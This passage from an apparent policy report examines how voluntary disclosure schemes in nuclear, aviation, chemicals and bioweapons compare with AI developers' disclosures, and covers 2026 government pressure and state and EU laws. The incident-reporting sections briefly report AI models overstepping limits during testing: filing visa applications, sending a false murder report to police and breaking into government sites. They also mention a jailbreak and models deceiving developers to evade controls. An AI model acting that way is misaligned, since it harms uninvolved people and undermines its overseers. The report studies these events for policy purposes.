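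Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation well, even though members' pollution did not fall any faster. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that joining also brought companies fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones.

The programme adopted the obvious remedy in 2005, when it made outside verification compulsory. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Members may have already made the easier improvements, so that certification came too late to add much. Or the certifiers may have checked whether companies had the right procedures rather than whether the procedures worked. Compliance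 reviews of AI safety frameworks could have the same weakness.

### Declarations on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, hoping to reduce suspicion. These declarations originally covered four areas. Members expanded them in 1991 and revised them in 2011, and the topics now include research laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories.

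Participation has grown but is still far from complete. The record is 113 reports in a year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), and 108 countries had reported by 12 September 2025. The convention has 189 members, so even in the record year only about 60 per cent reported. Some countries report once and then stop. Of the 19 members in the Middle East, as the unit defines the region, 17 have submitted at least one report since 1987, but only 13 reported in at least three of the past five years.

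Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a country faces no penalty for filing no report and is unlikely to be challenged for filing a false one. The convention's support unit, which has an authorised staff of four, collects the reports but does not verify them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and adds that hardly anyone analyses them. Many are also closed to the public, because the UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) page includes a country's report only with that country's consent.

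If a government ran a secret weapons programme in a laboratory it declared as a vaccine centre, its report would look much like an honest one. The declarations can still help a government that wants to comply, because it learns what its own laboratories are doing when it collects the information. But countries disagree about whether to build on them. According to a CBW Events report on talks in August 2025, some governments see voluntary transparency as a way to test ideas for verification, and others as a distraction from verification.

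### Five features compared

| | INPO | Aviation reports | Responsible Care, as founded | Biological declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | INPO and the plant's owner; other chief executives see rankings | NASA, not the regulator | The trade association | Other governments; the public only with consent |
| What protects the reporter? | Confidentiality | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Little formal protection, but companies graded themselves | The right to keep the report from the public |
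| Who verifies it? | Inspectors on site | NASA staff contact some reporters | Nobody, until outside certification | Nobody |
| What does silence cost? | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, possible action by the NRC | The chance of immunity | Expulsion in theory | Nothing |
| Does one accident harm all? | Yes, severely | Partly, but this matters little to a pilot deciding whether to report | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Not much |

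A shared reputation can lead companies to set up a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't ensure that the scheme works. Nuclear and chemical companies both feared accidents at other companies in their industry, but only the nuclear companies agreed to inspections with real consequences. Verification isn't always necessary. NASA can't check most of what pilots write in their voluntary safety reports, but pilots have little reason to invent mistakes. Verification matters much more when a company or government vouches for its own good conduct.

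The consequences of not disclosing seem to matter most. Pilots and nuclear operators lose something definite if they don't cooperate, whereas chemical companies and governments lost very little. Four schemes are too few to prove this, especially as they differ in many other ways.

### How far the comparison reaches

The Frontier Model Forum's powers resemble those of Responsible Care more than those of INPO. It does not inspect its members or, as far as the public knows, penalise them for failing to share a problem. Its confidential warnings resemble INPO's event reports, but to get closer to INPO, it would have to send inspectors into members' offices and show the results to rival chief executives. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are a step in that direction, but each company chooses its own evaluators, and no insurer or regulator has to act on their findings.

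Like NASA, CAISI receives information in confidence and cannot punish those who provide it. But NASA can offer pilots some protection from penalties because the FAA agreed to limit its own power to penalise them, and CAISI has nothing similar to offer developers. Aviation reports also come from individuals, whereas a company's managers decide what goes into an AI incident report. An engineer who notices a near miss may be more afraid of her employer than of any regulator, so copying the FAA's immunity would not be enough to make her speak up.

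The OECD's questionnaire most resembles the biological declarations. The public can read all of the answers, which is an improvement, but the OECD does not check whether they are true.

The small number of leading AI developers should help them cooperate. King and Lenox cite a long-standing argument that cooperation is easier in small groups, where one or two members may care enough to bear most of the burden, and the Forum has only six members. However, the Forum covers less of its industry than INPO, whose inspectors visit every American nuclear plant. Several important AI developers, including those in China, are not members of the Forum.

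Rivalry between AI developers is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without threatening its business. A Google engineer who inspected Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets. AI developers would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, who may know less about the systems.

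It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would hurt its competitors or send them new customers. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company at fault. Researchers could apply the same method to publicly traded AI companies, and the results would indicate how much reason developers have to police one another.

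AI also changes much faster than these industries. Some members challenged INPO's authority for its first five years, according to Wallace, but a lesson from one reactor could still be useful at another a decade later. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a scheme that took five years to establish itself would miss several generations. Quick screening like NASA's may therefore suit AI better than INPO's slower inspections.

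AI has no equivalent of the emissions data that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care. King and Lenox could test the programme only because US law already required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. If an AI scheme improved developers' reputations without making their models safer, outsiders might not find out for years.

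## How does pressure make voluntary disclosure expected?

Pilots and nuclear operators take part in their voluntary schemes because they would lose something definite by staying out. AI developers rarely face a fixed penalty for staying silent, so people who want disclosure have to put pressure on them in other ways. If they succeed, disclosure becomes expected. A company can still legally refuse, but officials, customers and its own staff will want an explanation.

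Pressure to disclose can come from staff, investors, government customers, a rival that discloses first, a public deadline, a ranking that names companies that haven't disclosed, or the threat that a government will pass a new law or use an existing legal power. Several of these often act at once, which makes it hard to tell what changed a company's conduct. A developer that publishes a safety framework a week after a rival does, a month before a summit and while a bill is pending could be responding to any of these, or could have planned to publish all along.

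### Rivals, deadlines and rankings

In June 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic already published how it tested its models and reduced their risks, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He still wanted a federal disclosure standard because companies might become less willing to be open as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

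In his account, Anthropic moved first and others followed, but government requests before Bletchley and at Seoul could explain the similar policies equally well. Imitation is a more plausible explanation when a rival quickly copies an unusual practice that no government has requested. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is probably the best example so far.

A public deadline should produce a cluster of disclosures around the due date, mostly from companies that agreed to it. The Seoul deadline of February 2025 fits this pattern fairly well, since most of the frameworks appeared after companies signed up at Seoul. However, Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline with little apparent consequence. The deadline seems to have led willing companies to publish sooner without getting reluctant ones to publish.

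A ranking could shame silent companies into publishing, but they might also publish because of a new law or a new head of policy. One way to tell is to compare disclosures that the ranking scores with similar ones that it doesn't score. Suppose a ranking gives credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy but not for publishing the rules on who can access a model's weights. If several companies soon publish the whistleblowing policy and keep the access rules private, the ranking probably had an effect. The record so far is discouraging. Four of nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, even though the Institute names companies that don't respond.

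### Staff, investors and government customers

Developers compete hard for researchers, so their staff can pressure them. Staff also know things that outside raters don't, such as which test results a developer left out of a system card. AI company staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", before Amodei wrote his essay on slowing development.

That sequence is weak evidence that staff pushed their employers into acting. The staff addressed Washington rather than their employers, and Anthropic had already offered in June to slow down under certain conditions. The evidence would be stronger if a company granted a specific request that it had earlier refused, especially if companies where many people signed conceded more than companies where few did. Staff pressure also depends on people feeling safe to apply it. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn may have discouraged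 others, even if the company's account of the dismissals is correct.

Investors gained more influence in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for a stock market listing by late June, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, so the law already requires some disclosure to investors. Investor pressure would lead to disclosure beyond that, such as a previously withheld safety result released because of a shareholder vote. There is little public evidence of this, and many investors would prefer an earlier product launch to a longer system card.

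A government can refuse to buy from a company that will not disclose. The Pentagon has used its purchasing power against a developer, though over a different issue. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic did not give in, and by late June the dispute had produced two lawsuits. Purchasing pressure is weaker when the government needs the product, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklisting.

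To show that government purchasing leads to disclosure, a researcher would look for a contract clause that requires a particular document, then check whether suppliers started producing it while companies that don't sell to the government did not. The Pentagon dispute isn't evidence of this because it was about how the military could use the models.

### Threatening an industry or a single company

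The threat of a law can fail to make developers cooperate even when they would all be better off cooperating. Suppose there are five developers. Cooperating with government testers costs each of them 5, and a strict law would cost each of them 40. Each developer that cooperates lowers the chance of the law by 10 percentage points, which saves it 4 on average. That is less than the 5 it spends, so it would rather leave cooperation to the others. Yet if all five cooperated, the chance of the law would fall by 50 points, saving each of them 20 on average.

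Now suppose that the government can impose the same cost of 40 on one company, and that the company can lower the chance of this by 50 percentage points by cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 20 to it whatever its rivals do. A government that can single out a company should therefore get more cooperation than one that can only threaten a general law. The example also suggests that if companies are cooperating because of a threat, they should change their conduct once the threat becomes credible, the most exposed should change most, and some should revert when the threat goes away.

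In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring certain AI developers to report their safety test results before releasing models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence. It would not identify the companies. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the requirement in January 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept their testing agreements with the government, which suggests that legal compulsion was not their only reason to cooperate.

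### Three agreements in May 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, while the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing models before release. According to The Next Web, the options ranged from advisory review to mandatory approval, and the agreements were partly a way to show cooperation before it became compulsory.

The timing supports that reading, but less than it first appears. Companies and governments usually need weeks to settle terms on trade secrets and security, so the talks had probably begun before the press reported a possible mandate. The companies may still have heard about the idea privately.

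Google's record also makes it harder to tell how much pressure mattered. In its March 2025 AI policy submission to the administration, summarised in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google urged officials to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements", so it had a clear reason to fear a mandate. But it also suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks. The agreement it signed 14 months later is close to that proposal, so a threat could have sped up Google's decision without having to change its mind.

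Alarm over Mythos explains why the other three companies signed better than imitation alone does. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed 21 months earlier, and the other three had shown no hurry to follow. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and The Next Web reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The three companies could expect to build similar models soon and had good reason to want the government's advice.

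Mythos also led officials to consider a mandate. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that models such as Mythos prompted White House officials to draft the order. Fear of the technology and fear of regulation therefore rose together, and nobody outside the companies can confidently separate them. The order Trump signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, yet none of the three is known to have withdrawn. This would count against the threat of a mandate as an explanation if that threat had gone away, but ten days later the Commerce Department gave every developer a new reason to stay on good terms with the government.

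### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and its own foreign employees. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic built Fable for the public, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

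The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (CNN, 2026) reports that the jailbreak came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a fellow member of the Frontier Model Forum.

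| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order inviting developers to offer early access |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both |
| 24 June | OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies; the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
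| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The US lifted the export controls after Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models, and tell the government about any malicious activity. Lutnick listed these promises in a letter that Reuters saw and described in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

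This is the clearest case in 2026 of a legal power producing a commitment to disclose. The government imposed a heavy burden on one company and withdrew it 18 days later, citing the company's promises. Some caution is warranted because the list of promises is Lutnick's account, and part of it describes things Anthropic was already doing. Before the launch, the company had worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable's safeguards by attacking them, and it kept customer data for 30 days to help detect attacks. The promise to cooperate on future releases looks like the largest new commitment.

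Lutnick also wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The June order's scheme could not become a mandatory licence, but in practice Anthropic had just needed the government's approval, under a different law, to put Fable 5 back on sale.

Other developers could learn from the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

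### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI's case is less clear because the government made a request rather than giving an order. A source told Axios that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

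In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but that it had accepted the limit because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners. Altman's comment on X supports Axios' account. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

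Pressure seems to have tightened the limits on OpenAI's release, but the company would probably have disclosed the model's abilities to officials anyway. OpenAI began showing them the model about a month before 26 June. This was before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain why OpenAI first disclosed those abilities. The company had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that it would launch with only about 20 partners or that the government would approve each one.

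OpenAI's own safety framework did not require it to hold the model back either. The company judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell short of its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, though it cited uncertainty about the tests as a reason for a phased release. The government's request therefore probably explains how narrow the launch was, and OpenAI's own caution may explain part of the staging. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic, its closest rival, had lost the ability to offer its best models to any customer. OpenAI would surely have noticed this while preparing a major launch, but it is impossible to know whether it would otherwise have refused the government's request.

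### Incident reports after the visa applications

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website. An official said the department had not processed any of them and that its systems were safe. Aydogan (2026) reports this in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios.

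The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was not optional. Trump had created the task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to a Polish report on the statement, TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the task force applied the demand to all AI companies and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. It named no penalty or means of enforcement.

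The demand came after Anthropic's report to the State Department, so it cannot have caused that report, but it may have affected what Anthropic did next. Officials also wanted immediate openness with the public, and late that Friday Anthropic published an account of several incidents, including a false murder report that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. The company may have been planning to publish anyway, and its legal duties in California and Europe could also explain its openness.

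Clayton's later remarks show that the duty was unsettled. On 17 October, eight days after the task force had described reporting as an obligation, he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. He had earlier argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly help people after they have been harmed, and don't tell a developer whom to warn or when.

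Measuring how long companies take to report incidents would test whether the demand worked. Anthropic had found the incidents by the end of September and told the State Department on 8 October, a delay of at least eight days. If the demand worked, the typical delay should shrink after 9 October, and companies should begin to report minor incidents they used to keep private. The delay should shrink most for incidents that no state or European law covers.

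The pressure also comes mostly from the US. TVN24 reports that OpenAI's models had earlier broken into government sites in Australia as well as the US. An Australian agency that wanted prompt notice from OpenAI could complain publicly or use Australian law, but it lacks the White House's influence over the company. It is unclear from accounts of the task force's statement whether American developers must also notify foreign victims promptly.

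### The Accord and its dates

Ten days before the task force's demand, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord at the White House. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, these are internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

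The Accord creates very little disclosure to anyone outside the company. The auditors report to the board, and the quoted text gives neither the public nor the government a right to see their findings. Each company also chooses how to carry out its audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

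On 3 December, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, to discuss putting the Accord into practice. Some press reports made the resulting dates sound more binding than they were. The Romanian outlet Mediafax wrote in *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* that the companies had "agreed" to hold the board meetings and "must" have minimum standards ready. The White House statement, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, describes the board meetings in less binding terms.

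| Due | What the companies are to do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed", in Reuters' paraphrase |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | "Agreed", in Reuters' paraphrase |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed", in the White House's words |
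| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to", in the White House's words |

None of these dates is legally enforceable, regardless of the White House's wording. Companies have to make only one item public, the announcement of a process, and they could meet that deadline with a page of general description. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine.

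Deadlines still help outsiders. Before 3 December, a signatory that had not hired an auditor could truthfully say it was working on it. From January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal will be newsworthy. The companies also have a reason to look good around then, because the task force had 120 days from 4 October to send Trump its recommendations. That makes them due about 1 February 2027, the day after the final deadline. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

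Outsiders will be able to compare the signatories with companies that attended the same meeting but did not sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were there, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Microsoft hires an outside auditor at about the same time as the signatories, something other than the Accord is probably responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI are poor test cases because they had promised before the signing to accept embedded evaluators. Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be better test cases.

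### Is this kind of pressure fair?

Critics of informal pressure can point to the events of June. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, then lost the use of the model after a letter that did not explain what was wrong with it. Companies are more likely to accept a rule if they can see what would break it. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry. The argument obviously served the company's interests, but it is persuasive because testers have found ways around the safeguards of every leading model.

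The New Indian Express reports that some people also thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon. This was easier to believe because the White House had removed CAISI director Collin Burns in April, apparently for having worked at Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the claim that officials acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had similar abilities to Mythos. Still, the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could let its partners' overseas employees use the model, while Anthropic received an order after its launch that barred even its own foreign staff. Timing explains part of the difference, since officials could not ask Anthropic to limit a launch that had already happened. But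 they could have asked it to fix the jailbreak before imposing a ban, and Anthropic's account suggests that they had given it only verbal evidence.

Companies with good access to the president can also push in the other direction. Mitchell reports that Trump postponed the June order after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. A small developer, or a charity worried about biological weapons, is unlikely to reach him on the day of a signing. The government's role in choosing customers for GPT-5.6 carries a similar risk, because a company with early access to a powerful security tool gains an advantage over competitors that officials did not choose.

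Defenders can reply that informal pressure is fast, which matters a great deal if millions of people already have a model that can break into banks. The Commerce Department got two models off the market within about a day, and the White House narrowed the GPT-5.6 launch before the public could use the model. The task force responded to the visa applications the day after the State Department heard about them. Legislators would have needed at least months, and by then each developer might have replaced its model.

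This is a good argument for giving officials an emergency power, but a much weaker one for leaving that power undefined. A law could let the government suspend a model the same day and still require written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. Anthropic complied with the directive but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a law on AI incidents and shutdowns, called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to fall back on an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

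Officials can also get sensitive information without such methods, or at least without using them openly. In a joint statement on 2 December, three federal agencies confirmed that US developers had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies and companies assessed the problem together and found no immediate and widespread threat. No official is known to have threatened anybody to get this disclosure, though by December every developer knew what the government could do.

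Unpredictable pressure may reduce disclosure in the long run. If reporting a flaw in another company's model can lead to a worldwide shutdown, engineers will think harder before they report the next one, and their lawyers may ask them not to write it down. The task force's warning about late reports creates a similar problem. Anthropic discovered in September that its model had filed a visa application in May. A company in that position has to choose between filing a report months late and hoping that nobody notices. The task force could avoid this by counting the time from when a developer learns of an incident, as the FAA's rule does for pilots.

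## Which disclosures has law taken over?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written into law several disclosures that began as voluntary practice: safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. These laws specify what a developer must report, to whom and by when, so the developer doesn't have to guess what officials will tolerate. Illinois will also require outside audits. None of the three state laws requires developers to submit models for government testing.

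### Which developers the laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with S.B. 315.

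All three state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers.

The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower than the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Office can add smaller models it considers dangerous. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models above the American threshold, from xAI and OpenAI, and about 15 between the two thresholds. The true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, because outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a developer used. Anthropic has written incident procedures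 to comply with California's law, which suggests it expects the law to apply to it. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which models qualify.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
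| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

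### Frameworks that bind their authors

California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws. New York's list is almost identical, and Illinois will require the same from 2028.

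The main change from the Seoul pledge is that a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. This brings a framework closer to Grossman's warranty, because breaking the promise now costs money. But the penalty is small. California's maximum for one violation is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and delaying a popular model could easily cost more.

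Developers also still decide what to promise. The state laws require thresholds but do not set them, and a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under these rules, Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge simply by explaining why. The laws may even encourage vagueness, since a promise only to "consider" an outside review is hard to break. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits this slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

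### Reports on the day of release

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the release, and no voluntary pledge clearly prohibited the delay. The state laws would, because they require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

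Calling a model "experimental" would probably not postpone the deadline. Under all three laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use. The laws exempt access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but a developer would have a weak case for claiming that exemption for a chatbot open to the public.

Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. These requirements make it somewhat harder to use security as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result. But the laws don't list the tests a developer must run, so when a result is missing, readers still can't tell whether the developer ran the test.

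Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty goes well beyond the 2023 White House pledge, which covered only public releases. Because the summaries are confidential, officials may learn about a powerful unreleased model without the public being told.

### The incidents that count

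State deadlines for reporting an incident run from when the developer discovers it or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that first learns in September of an incident that happened in May is not already late. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to warn a suitable authority.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the deadlines suggest. It covers four events:

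- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

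The theft of a model's weights would not meet the first of these conditions until somebody got hurt. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would probably not qualify either. An AI agent that broke into a company's network would trigger the 72-hour deadline only if the incident also met one of the four conditions. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because it depends on whether OpenAI's models deceived the company and how much danger this created. The White House's demand for incident reports in October was much broader than the state laws, but no comparable statute backed it.

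Europe's definition of a serious incident includes serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment. CSIS lists the Code of Practice's reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. European officials should therefore hear about more incidents than American officials do, though sometimes later.

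The public will see little of the incident reports. The three states exempt them from freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few developers and define incidents so narrowly, the first publications may contain almost nothing.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must each hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

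Many of the details in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deal with conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it to copy them or take notes. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would raise a question under these rules, because the two run a joint business group and it is unclear whether that counts as a financial interest.

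The audit is a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' sense, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The public would still get more than the Accord promises, because auditors under the Accord report to the company's board.

An auditor also depends on staff who are willing to talk. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that New York's Act does not. California's protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who talked to one might have to rely on other laws for protection.

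### Europe's optional Code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them from cyberattacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. These duties are broadly worded, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. A developer that chooses to sign and follow the Code has a recognised way to show that it is meeting these duties.

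The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta and other non-signatories must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. In its guidance, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign has more freedom over its methods but must defend each one.

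Signatories of the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by June 2026. It may have written one for the AI Office, as the Code requires, and kept it from the public without breaking the Code.

The Code goes further than California or New York on outside testing. It requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that the Act itself contains no such duty, according to CSIS. Both exceptions are open to dispute, but a developer that relies on them has to justify doing so to a regulator that can fine it. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion is $600 million.

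### A path to law, or a limit on it?

CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". In the findings of the California and New York laws, lawmakers described frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily. They argued for a mandate on the grounds that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or inadequate.

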